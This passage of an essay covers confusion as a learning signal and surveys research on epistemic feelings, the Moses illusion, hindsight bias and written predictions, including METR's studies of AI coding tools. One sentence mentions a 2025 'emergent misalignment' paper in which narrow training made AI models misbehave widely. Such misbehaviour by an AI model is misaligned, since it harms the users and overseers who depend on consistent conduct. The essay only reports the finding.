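If confusion makes people repair their models, confusing them on purpose should help them learn. *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014), by Sidney D'Mello, Blair Lehman and their colleagues, reports two experiments that tested this. D'Mello and Graesser describe both, along with a third experiment. Learners discussed examples of scientific studies with two animated characters, a tutor called Dr. Williams and a fellow student called Chris. Many of the studies had a methodological flaw, which the learner had to find. In the control trials, neither character said anything false. In the other trials, the characters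 contradicted each other, with one or both of them wrong, and asked the learner whose opinion had more scientific merit. The program corrected every false statement before the end.

The contradictions confused some learners, and those learners gained substantially more from the contradictory trials than from the control trials. This was true of both multiple-choice questions and tests that asked them to find flaws in studies very unlike the ones they had discussed. The contradictions made no difference to how much the other learners learned.

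Confusion was hard to measure because learners were reluctant to admit to it, so the researchers also looked at how they answered questions asked just after a contradiction. This fits an earlier finding that students rarely tell a computer tutor they are confused. Only one of the 1,167 replies that 28 students gave AutoTutor contained an outright "I'm confused", even though videos of the sessions showed plenty of emotion. But a wrong answer to a follow-up question is only indirect evidence of confusion, since a learner who believed the wrong character without any doubt would also give one.

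The cause of the gains is also unclear, because the experimenters controlled who heard a contradiction but not who became confused by it. Perhaps the learners who became confused were the ones paying attention, and their attention produced the gains. D'Mello and Graesser think people learn from the thinking they do to resolve confusion, not from the feeling alone. Lehman (2014), in *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, likewise writes that learners must work to resolve their confusion before it leads to an actual gain.

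Observational studies also link confusion to learning. Physics students working with human tutors rarely learned a concept unless they had first reached an impasse, whatever the tutor explained. When observers recorded the emotions of 34 AutoTutor users every five minutes, only confusion predicted how much they learned. In the doorbell study, people whose confusion rose, levelled off and then declined did better on a later comprehension test than people whose confusion kept rising. That last result may only mean that understanding ends confusion, since people who worked out the fault would be less confused and also score higher.

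Learners can feel confused even when they have made no mistake. In *Promoting Learning by Inducing and Scaffolding Cognitive Disequilibrium and Confusion*, Lehman had the tutor tell people who had answered correctly that they were wrong, and they reported more confusion. D'Mello and Graesser add that such learners took longer to respond and spent more time on an explanatory text. They also report that these learners learned more than people who got accurate feedback, but only if the false feedback had confused them. As in the chatroom, the learner's model was right and the report was false, whereas the trivia players felt confused when their own beliefs were false. Because confusion arises in both cases, it can't by itself show whether the person's model or the new information is wrong.

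### What the feeling is about

Santiago Arango-Muñoz once arrived at Madrid airport without his passport. He felt sure he had checked the night before that it was packed, and he was puzzled not to find it in his bag. All the evidence suggested that his memory was wrong. Two weeks later, the hotel called to say the passport had turned up behind a table in his room. He had seen it that night, but had left it on the table next to his luggage and must have knocked it off in the morning.

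Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian (2014) tell this story in *Epistemic feelings, epistemic emotions*, which reviews what philosophers think such feelings are about. His puzzlement may have been about the passport, about the state of his own memory, or about nothing at all, just an unpleasant sensation that happened to come at a useful time. Which of these is true affects what anyone is entitled to conclude from being confused.

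Ronald de Sousa ties the feeling most closely to the world. He holds that feelings make certain objects and ways of proceeding stand out, which gives explicit reasoning premises to start from. At the airport, for example, the night before suddenly seems worth thinking about. If he is right, a person can treat confusion as a clue about the situation, including what other people have said about it, much as Yudkowsky does. But on de Sousa's account, fear, greed and trust also influence what people find convincing. A claim may stand out because it is threatening, so anyone using the feeling as evidence has to rule that out.

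Joëlle Proust thinks that epistemic feelings evaluate a person's own mental actions. Before trying to remember a name, people have a sense of whether they will succeed, and afterwards a sense of whether the answer is right. Confusion, on this view, would mean that an attempt to understand something is going badly, which is primarily evidence about the thinker. To conclude that the stranger's story is false, the thinker also needs the premise that they usually understand true stories of that kind, and only someone who knows how ambulance crews behave can supply it.

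Jérôme Dokic comes closest to claiming that the feelings represent nothing, or at least nothing beyond the body. He compares them to the sensations of a water diviner. The twitch in the diviner's hands is not about water, but if it occurred reliably above underground streams, one could use it to find them. On this account, confusion is useful as a signal only to the extent that it has been reliable, and introspection can't establish how reliable it has been. An experiment by Asher Koriat and Ravit Nussinson gives some reason for caution. When people contracted the muscle that draws the eyebrows together while working on a task, the task felt more effortful. If confusion works the same way, frowning could produce part of the feeling.

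Arango-Muñoz argues in *The nature of epistemic feelings* (2014) that epistemic feelings have content, even when a person can't put it into words. They have a positive or negative quality and a specific object, which the person may be unable to identify. A friend of his felt uneasy as he left a railway station in the south of France to start a cycling tour. The friend gradually realised that he had forgotten something, but he didn't know until he got out of the car that it was his favourite hat, which was still on the train. Similarly, someone with a name on the tip of their tongue can reject wrong names at once without being able to produce the right one.

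This is the most encouraging view for anyone who hopes to find out what their confusion is about, because they can use a feeling with a definite object to test guesses. But Arango-Muñoz draws his cases from memory, where the missing item exists. The students in front of the radiator had no forgotten fact to recover. They needed a new idea, and it isn't obvious that a feeling can point to one.

He also thinks that a feeling of difficulty prompts a person to change strategy, and that a feeling of error prompts them to check the result. He attributes these feelings to quick, unconscious mechanisms that rely on cues. Psychologists have proposed cues such as how familiar a question is or how easily an answer comes to mind. These mechanisms do not examine whether the answer is true, so a feeling of error would be a good reason to check the answer before rejecting it.

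The philosopher Anne Meylan doubts that surprise, curiosity and the rest are all the same kind of state. She counts surprise as an emotion, which presents an event as having some property and is incorrect if the event lacks it. Curiosity seems to her more like a desire, which can be satisfied or unsatisfied but not mistaken. If she is right, surprise at a claim might be evidence against it, but curiosity about it is not.

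These feelings also change with the concepts a person brings to them. Koriat and his colleagues had people study 60 pairs of words and predict how many they would recall after ten minutes, a day or a week. People asked about only one interval made about the same prediction whichever interval it was, unless the question asked how much they would forget. In a later experiment by Bridgid Finn, asking people whether they would forget an item produced better-calibrated predictions than asking whether they would remember it. Asking "what here confuses me?" might likewise bring out a feeling that "do I understand this?" does not, though neither experiment tested confusion. But Arango-Muñoz notes that dwelling on how unreliable memory is may cause a feeling of uncertainty strong enough to interfere with remembering.

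## Why confusion often fails to arise

Without the feedback that the trivia players got, a person can look at an error and feel no confusion. Sometimes perception removes the mismatch before the person notices it.

### Trick playing cards

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, briefly showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Each student saw five cards, one to four of which had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. A card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to one second. After each exposure, the student reported what they had seen. Two correct descriptions in a row counted as recognition.

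The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise a normal card and 114 for a trick one. They recognised every normal card within 350 milliseconds, but failed to recognise about one trick card in ten even after a full second.

Until then, they mostly saw ordinary cards. All but one of the 28 reported a trick card as a normal one at some point, often quite confidently. They took a red six of spades for either the normal six of spades or the six of hearts. Half the students saw red spades or clubs as an in-between colour, such as purple, "rusty black" or black in red light. The experimenters had painted the cards themselves and couldn't quite match the usual red, but only 15% of the students saw in-between colours on normal hearts and diamonds painted with the same red.

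Some students gradually or suddenly began to feel that something was wrong with a card without being able to say what, which is close to a definition of confusion. Six of them complained about the position of the symbols. They had reason to, because they were calling red spades "hearts" or black hearts "spades", and the two symbols point in opposite directions on a card. Four of the six went on to recognise the card, but two never did. Sixteen students became so confused that they could no longer make out what they had seen. One said of a red spade, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!" No normal card had this effect. But students could also doubt the wrong feature, and two became unsure of the number of symbols after they had got it right.

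It is reasonable to report a normal card at first. To use invented numbers, suppose a student thinks that one card in 10,000 has the wrong colour, and that a glimpse of heart shapes on a black card is 100 times as likely if the card really shows hearts. After one such glimpse, the odds are still 100 to 1 that the card is an ordinary spade. A second independent glimpse makes the odds even, and a third makes them 100 to 1 that it is a trick card. In the experiment, however, one student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Bruner and Postman thought that the similar shapes of hearts and spades gave such people slight confirmation of their answer, and that hardly anything could then change their minds.

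They described the students as resisting the unexpected, but that interpretation is in doubt. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, by Horner and Tung in 2011, and classes its outcome as mixed. Horner and Tung concluded that their findings did not fit with "resistance to incongruities". The students could instead have recognized trick cards more slowly because they were reasonably cautious, as in the calculation above.

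### The Moses illusion

People can also miss an error in a sentence they have plenty of time to read. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even if they know that Noah built the Ark. The question presupposes something false, but it doesn't feel ill-posed.

The psychologists Erickson and Mattson demonstrated this "Moses illusion" in 1981, and Buttner (2002) tabulates their results. People missed the error 52.3% of the time when questions appeared on a computer, though the experimenters used only four such questions. In printed booklets, people missed it 35.8% of the time in questions and 26.5% of the time in statements they had to judge true or false. The experimenters checked that participants knew the relevant facts, so ignorance does not explain the result. Politeness might explain a little of it, because someone who notices the error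 may answer the question they think was meant. People judging a statement have less reason to do that, yet they still missed about a quarter of the errors.

According to *The Moses illusion*, the best-supported explanation is that people check a question in two passes. They first compare it quickly with what they know, and they inspect the wording carefully only if that comparison flags a possible mismatch. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures to whom God gave commands involving water, so Moses is close enough to Noah to pass the quick comparison. The illusion disappears if the question names Nixon instead.

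This fits D'Mello and Graesser's idea of a threshold for confusion. It also means that people who know the truth can still accept a false claim, because one that closely resembles the truth may never prompt them to recall the fact that contradicts it.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In other cases, the person has no detailed knowledge for an error to contradict, but feels as if they do. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe how they tested for it:

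1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
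5. They rated their understanding again.

The ratings fell by about half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.49), according to later researchers' estimate from two of the studies. People overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other psychologists have since found the illusion in children, experts, and people's views about government policies. University graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field, but not everyday ones, so education can worsen the illusion in the area where people most trust their own judgment.

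People who rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something did not necessarily overrate it at first, since writing a bad explanation might just make them modest. Tests of knowledge are more convincing. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, cite a study in which most people, including many experts, could not correctly draw or identify the position of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame. In a 2020 international survey, *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, over 70% of participants said they could explain climate change, but only about 41% picked the correct definition and explanation from the options offered.

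Psychologists don't agree on why people overestimate how well they understand devices. Zemla and Corral suspect that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. They asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices, such as a stapler and a car. Students who saw a picture of each device whole averaged 5.37 out of 7, while those who saw it opened up or in pieces averaged 4.22. The difference appeared for every device except a spray bottle. In a second experiment, without pictures, true-or-false questions about mechanisms lowered people's ratings compared with questions about function.

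This can't be the full explanation, because Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for earthquakes and tides, which nobody operates. To look for a different cause, Gaviria and Corredor had students rate their understanding of events in their country's history while some of them also held patterns and syllables in memory. The extra memory load had no direct effect. In a later analysis, students who did worse on the memory tasks showed a larger illusion, and more analytical students showed a smaller one, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had not planned the comparison.

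Whatever its cause, the illusion keeps confusion from arising. A person with only a vague idea of how bicycles work has no definite expectation about where the chain goes, so a drawing with the chain in the wrong place may look fine to them.

### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

Yudkowsky could find the stranger's story in the chatroom forced only if he was able to doubt it. Descartes thought that people understand a claim before deciding whether to accept it, whereas Spinoza thought that they accept it in the act of understanding it and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. If Spinoza was right, a tired or distracted person will tend to believe false reports.

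In a 1990 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, participants read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "A tica is a fox", and then saw the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone interrupted them and they had to respond to it. Later they correctly remembered 55% of the true statements without the tone and 58% with it. For false statements, the tone reduced the figure from 55% to 35%.

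Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) found in *You can't not believe everything you read* that such errors can influence decisions. In one of their experiments, which Yudkowsky recounts in *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, participants read crime reports aloud from a screen, where the text colour showed which statements were false. Some false statements made the crime sound worse and others made it sound more excusable. Participants then recommended a prison term of up to 20 years. Those who also had to watch for the digit 5 recommended an average of 11.15 years when the false statements were damning and 5.83 when they were excusing. Those who could give the reports their full attention recommended 7.03 and 6.03 years. Distraction increased the effect of the false statements from one year to more than five.

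Later experiments challenge Gilbert's explanation. *Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) repeated the interruption experiment with some statements that tell you almost nothing if they are false, such as that a tica is a fox, and others that still tell you something, such as that a person owns a television. Interruption impaired people's memory that a statement was false only when its being false was uninformative. A second experiment measured how quickly people recognised a word such as "optimist" after reading a related description of someone. This took 626 milliseconds if they knew the description was true, 698 if they didn't yet know, and 721 if they knew it was false. If people believed every description they understood, they should have been as fast when they didn't yet know as when they knew it was true. However, the experiments had only 20 and 16 participants.

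In *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment with a preregistered plan and varied how plausible the statements were. The bias towards truth did not hold for implausible statements, which people seemed to register as false from the start.

A tendency to guess "true" can also look like belief. Suppose people remember 30% of the labels, whether true or false, and guess "true" 60% of the time when they have forgotten. They will get 72% of the true statements right but only 58% of the false ones, even though they remember both equally well. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. Their 208 participants read claims about invented brands, most of them marked as true or false, and remembered both labels about equally well, whether most of the claims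 they saw were true or most were false.

The dispute continues. *Processing of veracity cues*, a 2025 study of memory for stories about events, again found that people more often misremembered false details as true. The sentencing results also don't depend on a memory test, although readers who were searching for a 5 may have missed the colour of the text and so never learned that a statement was false.

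On balance, the evidence is against Spinoza's claim that people believe everything they understand. It suggests that background knowledge can make people doubt a claim as soon as they hear it, which should help them notice confusion. People who lack such knowledge are less protected. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann point out in *You don't have to believe* that most of the support for Gilbert comes from studies that used invented facts, such as facts about an imaginary animal called a "glark".

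### Explanations that end the search too early

Peirce's point that a false belief can end an inquiry also applies to explanations. The philosopher J. D. Trout has argued that people treat the sense of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct, even though that sense can come from overconfidence or from hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning it.

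It takes little to give people a false sense of understanding. Zemla and Corral cite a study in which people who had watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely, even though a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". In other experiments, people thought they understood a finding about the brain better when it came with brain images instead of a bar graph containing the same information. People also thought they understood a phenomenon better when told that scientists understood it.

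Researchers can do the same with their own results. The blogger awestover was working on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images into short codes and reconstruct them. He looked at which coloured shapes had similar codes, tried to work out which features the network was using to group them, decided he had found the answer and moved on. Then he realised he had never trained the network, so the codes were random. He had felt no confusion because his explanation seemed to fit, but he could presumably have found one just as easily for another random grouping.

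Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models call a related mistake an "interpretability illusion". In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described it in BERT, an AI model that processes text. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a particular neuron. In one collection of text, these sentences might share an obvious theme, making it seem convincing that the neuron detected that theme. The problem appeared only when they checked another collection, where the same neuron could respond most strongly to sentences with a different theme.

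AI may also give people explanations that satisfy them too soon. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people mistake what a search engine or an AI could tell them for what they know, and that they may take a shallow answer for a deep one if they trust its source. It predicts that these illusions will grow as answers become easier to get. Experiments on internet access are consistent with this, since people believe they understand things better when they can look them up. But an AI can also answer follow-up questions about a mechanism, which might expose gaps that a web page would not, so the prediction needs testing on AI-written explanations.

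### What helps

Explaining how something works seems to reveal gaps in understanding better than defending a belief does. In another study that Zemla and Corral cite, people rated their understanding of political policies, then either listed reasons for a policy or explained how it works. Only those who explained how it works lowered their ratings. Asking "why do I believe this?" may therefore leave the illusion of understanding intact, while asking "what happens first, and what does that cause?" exposes the gaps. Noticing the gaps doesn't fill them, though, and the lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate.

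Awestover uses a similar test when he teaches mathematics. He estimates that nine in ten students say yes when he asks whether something makes sense, but when he asks them to explain it back, many of them turn out not to understand it.

Either test could have missed his own mistake with the autoencoder, because he could have explained his theory fluently. He needed to ask which groupings the theory ruled out, and whether an untrained network would have produced a grouping that looked just as convincing. The psychologist Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that all explanations are incomplete and that scientists should treat them as provisional. Stating a theory as a formal model helps, because vague wording can no longer hide what the theory fails to predict.

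For claims that other people make, the crime reports suggest a simpler precaution, which is not to read unreliable material while doing something else.

Bruner and Postman's card experiment suggests that it also helps to have met an anomaly before. Students who saw a trick card before any other card needed 360 milliseconds on average to recognise it. Practice on normal cards didn't help, as students who had it averaged 420. But after one trick card, students recognised the next in 230 milliseconds, and after two or three they needed only 84. The design does not fully separate this effect from general practice, and the students had learned to expect one particular kind of oddity. In a separate trial, Bruner and Postman included a card with eleven diamonds, labelled as the fifteen of diamonds. People often doubted the number first, which was wrong, and then the suit and colour, which were correct.

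## Writing down predictions before looking

Even someone with a definite expectation can forget it as soon as she learns the answer, because hindsight bias makes the outcome seem predictable. If she gave an outcome a 5% chance and it happens, its surprisal is 4.3 bits. If she misremembers her estimate as 40%, the surprisal seems to be only 1.3 bits, and she has little reason to suspect her model. Writing down the 5% beforehand lets her check her estimate instead of relying on memory.

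### How an outcome changes the expectation

Fischhoff (1975) gave people a passage about a historical or clinical event that had four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence, each presenting a different outcome as true, so three of the four read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been. People gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened. Someone who accepts an invented report may therefore come to feel that they would have expected it.

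People's memories of their own predictions also shift once they learn the outcome. Blank and colleagues describe a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later remembered their predictions as closer to the actual outcomes than they had been. One explanation is that people fit a new fact into what they already know as soon as they hear it, and then can't recover how things looked without it. In early experiments, warning people about the bias or urging them to think harder made little difference.

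The evidence for hindsight bias is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, from the same replication database that covers the card experiment, lists three repeats of Fischhoff's study. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and two failed, including one from 2025. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the bias both when comparing separate groups and when comparing the same people's judgments before and after. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning it. A written prediction guards mainly against that shift in memory.

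Psychologists have long suspected that hindsight bias makes people overconfident about their next judgment, but Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, reports finding no earlier experiment that established this.

### Research results that seem obvious

In 1977, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff looked for the same bias in people's reactions to scientific studies. According to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), all participants read how some experiments had been set up. The hindsight group also learned the results, while the foresight group considered the same results as hypothetical. The hindsight group found the results less surprising and thought them more likely to recur if someone repeated the experiment. Asking people to explain how the opposite result could have happened reduced the bias but did not remove it. FORRT's *On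 the psychology of experimental surprises* records one successful replication, with 608 participants and an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

An explanation can make a result look even more obvious. In another experiment that Munnich and colleagues cite, people saw either the real result or its opposite for each of 12 studies of teaching methods. They rated a result as more obvious when it came with an explanation.

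Yudkowsky uses a similar trick in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He quotes a historian who dismissed research on soldiers in the Second World War as laboured common sense, then lists some findings, such as that better educated soldiers had more trouble adjusting. He asks readers how many they could have predicted, then tells them that the researchers found the reverse of every item. Readers who had found the list plausible had accepted false claims without feeling confused.

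Munnich and colleagues ran two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, and found little hindsight bias. But all their participants had to explain how each study could have turned out differently before they rated their surprise, and the researchers suspect that this removed the bias. If so, the same exercise could partly help someone who has already seen a result and can no longer predict it.

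In the same experiments, people who were more surprised by a result usually thought it less likely to recur. This held for all four results among the online workers and for three of the four among the students. People seem to treat surprise as a reason to doubt a report, as Yudkowsky recommends. Hindsight bias would then make them too trusting, because it removes some of the surprise.

### Guessing before and after the answer

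Brod, Greve and colleagues (2022), in *Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information*, tested how committing to a guess affects recall. They gave 23 pupils aged 10 to 14 90 facts of the form "X out of 10 animal species are insects". For half the facts, the pupils guessed the number and then saw it. For the other half, they saw the number first and then stated what they would have guessed. After each half, they tried to recall the correct numbers.

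Guesses made beforehand were off by 2.36 on average, compared with 1.63 for "guesses" made afterwards. The researchers varied which facts were in each half, so hindsight probably explains the gap.

Predicting first did not significantly improve the pupils' memory overall, but it changed which facts they remembered. When they predicted first, they best remembered the facts closest to their guesses and those furthest from them. When they gave their estimates afterwards, the more unexpected a fact was, the less well they remembered it, so they tended to forget the facts that most contradicted their picture of the world.

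Brod and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which widen about a second and a half after an unexpected event. They expected more widening to go with better memory for unexpected facts, but the first experiment showed no such link. A Covid lockdown had stopped that experiment after 24 children, fewer than planned, and one child's data were unusable. In a second experiment, 28 university students predicted all 90 numbers. Their memory followed the same pattern, more strongly for guesses they were confident about. This time, when a guess was off by six or more, more widening went with better recall.

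To see why the two experiments differed, the researchers reanalysed the second 1,000 times, each time using a random 45 facts per person. Only 260 of these analyses found the link, so the first experiment could easily have missed a real effect. However, the positive result comes from one small experiment (p = 0.027) and needs repeating.

*Lighting the wick in the candle of learning* (Brod and Breitwieser, 2019) reports an earlier experiment, with data from 29 students, that compared predicting a number with thinking of a relevant example. Curiosity about the answer averaged 5.57 out of 10 after a prediction and 5.13 after an example, and the students' eyes reacted more strongly to the answer when they had predicted it. But they remembered about 60% of the answers either way. Brod and Breitwieser suggest that committing to a specific outcome makes people care more about the gap in their knowledge.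 They had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, but the effects on curiosity were small.

Predicting may also affect which kind of surprise the body responds to. In *Seeing the Error in My “Bayes”*, Colantonio, Bascandziev and colleagues (2023) had some children predict how objects would displace water and others judge the same events afterwards. Pupil dilation tracked Bayesian surprise, the amount by which an ideal reasoner would revise the child's beliefs, only among children who predicted first. It did not track surprisal, a measure of how improbable the outcome was given those beliefs, in either group. These experiments suggest that a large error has a stronger effect on someone who has committed to an answer, though none of them asked people whether they felt confused.

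### A prediction that can fail

A useful prediction written before an experiment includes a range for a specific quantity, the probability that the result will fall within that range, and what the person will do or believe if it doesn't. "This should help" is too vague because almost any improvement would fit it.

Suppose a researcher has an AI model that solves 60% of 200 math word problems. She plans to train it further on worked solutions to other problems because she thinks they will teach it to reason in steps. Her best guess is that it will then solve 70%. Even if she knew that its true success rate would be 70%, chance alone would move its score on 200 problems by about four points or more one time in five. An 80% range of 66% to 74% would therefore leave no room for her doubt about the effect of the training. She instead gives an 80% probability to a score between 63% and 77%, and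 divides the other 20% between lower and higher scores.

| Score after training | Probability | Surprisal | What she plans to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 5% | 4.3 bits | Check the training run and the script that marks the answers, then reconsider the method |
| 60% to just under 63% | 10% | 3.3 bits | Test the AI model on more problems |
| 63% to 77% | 80% | 0.3 bits | Carry on |
| Above 77% | 5% | 4.3 bits | Search the training data for copies of the test problems |

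The AI model scores 91%. She had given scores above 77% a 5% chance. Suppose she had also thought there was a 3% chance that test problems had got into the training data, and an 80% chance that such a leak would push the score above 77%. Her chance of both a leak and a score that high was then 2.4%, so she should now think there is a 48% chance (2.4/5) that a leak occurred. Without the table, she might have celebrated the improvement she had hoped for.

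An 80% range should miss one time in five, so a miss is a reason to make the planned checks before giving up the idea. Someone whose ranges are too narrow will get too many misses and may stop taking them seriously. Psychologists call setting ranges too narrow overprecision, and Moore and Schatz link it to more surprise later in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*.

She also needs a prediction for the case where her idea is wrong, perhaps because any extra practice with mathematics would help as much as worked solutions. She could train a second copy of the AI model on the same problems with only the final answers, and predict that it will score between 56% and 66%. If she would have predicted 63% to 77% for that copy too, she can't tell from a score of 70% for the first one whether it learned to reason in steps. The blogger who found meaning in the random codes of his untrained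 autoencoder had no such comparison. Matthew Rahtz, an AI researcher, routinely did a check before each training run.

### Collecting other people's forecasts

A researcher can also ask other people for predictions. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to forecast how hard online workers would work at a dull typing task under various incentives. The average forecast was closer to the results than nearly all the individual ones, and senior academics did no better than junior ones. Recorded forecasts also make it harder for readers to claim afterwards that they knew the result all along. This was one use of the survey that preceded a 2025 paper on "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training made AI models misbehave much more widely.

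METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large, mature software projects for a trial of AI coding tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading AI models at the time.

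The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. The researchers also offered money for accurate predictions to 34 experts in economics, who predicted a cut of 39%, and 54 in machine learning, who predicted 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

After the study, the programmers still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. Weeks of using the tools had barely changed their minds. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they knew fairly well which tasks would take longer. But they could do each task for the first time only once, either with AI or without it, so no single task could contradict their belief about AI and confuse them. A written prediction helps only if someone also measures the outcome it refers to.

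The slowdown surprised the researchers, so they examined 21 possible explanations, including faults in their own experiment, such as programmers secretly using AI when they shouldn't. They found evidence for five, including the programmers' familiarity with their projects and the unreliability of the AI, whose suggestions the programmers accepted less than 44% of the time. They found evidence against six and could not settle the other ten. They warn against extending the result to other programmers, smaller projects or later AI models.

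For a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study, work on more than 800 tasks with newer tools. According to METR (2026), the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse.

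METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but can't say by how much. Its first study design relied on the assumption that programmers would submit the same tasks whether or not they might have to do them without AI. That assumption failed as the tools became popular. METR has since surveyed people directly about how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) calls surveys a useful complement to other evidence, but a flawed one because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

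### Can a prediction blind you?

A person looking for one number may overlook everything else in the data. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students an invented dataset of the body mass index of 1,786 people and the steps each took on one day, with men and women in separate files. Plotting steps against body mass index revealed a picture of a gorilla waving. Some students were asked to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and to say what else they could conclude. The others were asked only what they concluded from the data.

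Students without hypotheses were more likely to find the gorilla, with an odds ratio of 4.8 (p = 0.034, N = 33). Yanai and Lercher describe this as almost five times more likely, but an odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. For example, an odds ratio of 4.8 would raise a 30% chance to about 67%, a little more than double. With only 33 students, the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

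Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, reply that nobody can explore data without a hypothesis, because even a hunch about what might be interesting guides where a person looks. They compare the experiment to a magician's misdirection. In a similar study, 83% of expert radiologists searching lung scans for signs of cancer missed a gorilla 48 times the size of the nodules they were looking for. Felin and colleagues presume that the radiologists would have found it if someone had asked them to look for anything unusual. They also consider the gorilla as irrelevant to discovery as a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist. Everyone already knows what a gorilla looks like, whereas a scientist often needs a theory to see that a pattern matters. Physicists, for example, found gravitational waves because they could work out from a theory what kind of detector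 to build.

Yanai and Lercher (2021) reply in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that the distraction was deliberate, since they wanted to know whether hypotheses distract people. They used the gorilla only to check whether a student had plotted the data. Plotting can also reveal clusters and outliers that matter. They accept that everyone brings background knowledge to a dataset, but reserve the word "hypothesis" for an idea that a person sets out to test. One of their examples comes from the work of Denis Noble, a co-author of the critique. His colleagues measured an electric current in the heart that behaved so oddly that they called it the "funny" current. They knew what normal heart currents looked like, but had not set out to test any idea about this one.

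Both sides are partly right. The heart researchers needed expectations to find the current funny, as Felin and colleagues would insist, but they did not need to have predicted it. The experiment is weak evidence about people who write down their own predictions. The students with hypotheses had three extra questions to answer, none of which required a plot, so they may have had less time or patience for the open question. They were also about twice as likely to give up early or never start, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

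A person can both predict and explore if she makes her prediction first and keeps exploring after she has checked it. She can also predict more than the one number she cares about. A student who had sketched the cloud of points he expected would have had to plot the data to check his sketch, and would have seen the gorilla.

Anything a researcher finds by exploring data needs its own test, because a large dataset contains many odd patterns by chance. Yanai and Lercher describe how one of them worked this way with a team studying tumours. The team expected cancer cells to move through a series of known states as a tumour grew, but found little support for this in the data. They did find an unusual and poorly understood state, so they collected more data to find out whether it was real.

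## Drills for noticing confusion

A researcher who knows a result is coming can write down a prediction. The traveller with the flight email had no such warning, and nobody writes down what they expect from every message they open. People who teach others to notice confusion therefore try to make it a reflex, so that a faint "that's odd" leads to a next step even without a written prediction.

### A plan with a trigger

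CFAR's basic tool for this is the trigger-action plan, a rehearsed rule of the form "when X happens, I do Y". Its handbook (CFAR, 2021) describes four steps, which are choosing a goal, picking a trigger that will occur anyway, deciding on an action, and rehearsing the link between them. Someone who wants more exercise might decide to look at the stairs when she feels the metal handle of the office door. "When I go inside" would be a worse trigger because it is less precise, and "take the stairs" would be a worse action because it needs willpower. Looking at the stairs needs hardly any, and it reminds her that she meant to climb them. CFAR used to recommend the larger action, until its teachers followed up with participants and found that many had in effect learned to feel guilty about taking the lift.

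A trigger can also be a thought or a feeling, so the method can be applied to confusion:

1. **Goal:** catch forced explanations before acting on them.
2. **Trigger:** the words "that's odd" or "I guess it must be…", spoken or thought. A frown will do for someone who doesn't think in words.
3. **Action:** write down the two things that conflict, one per line.
4. **Rehearsal:** imagine the trigger and the action together, from start to finish.

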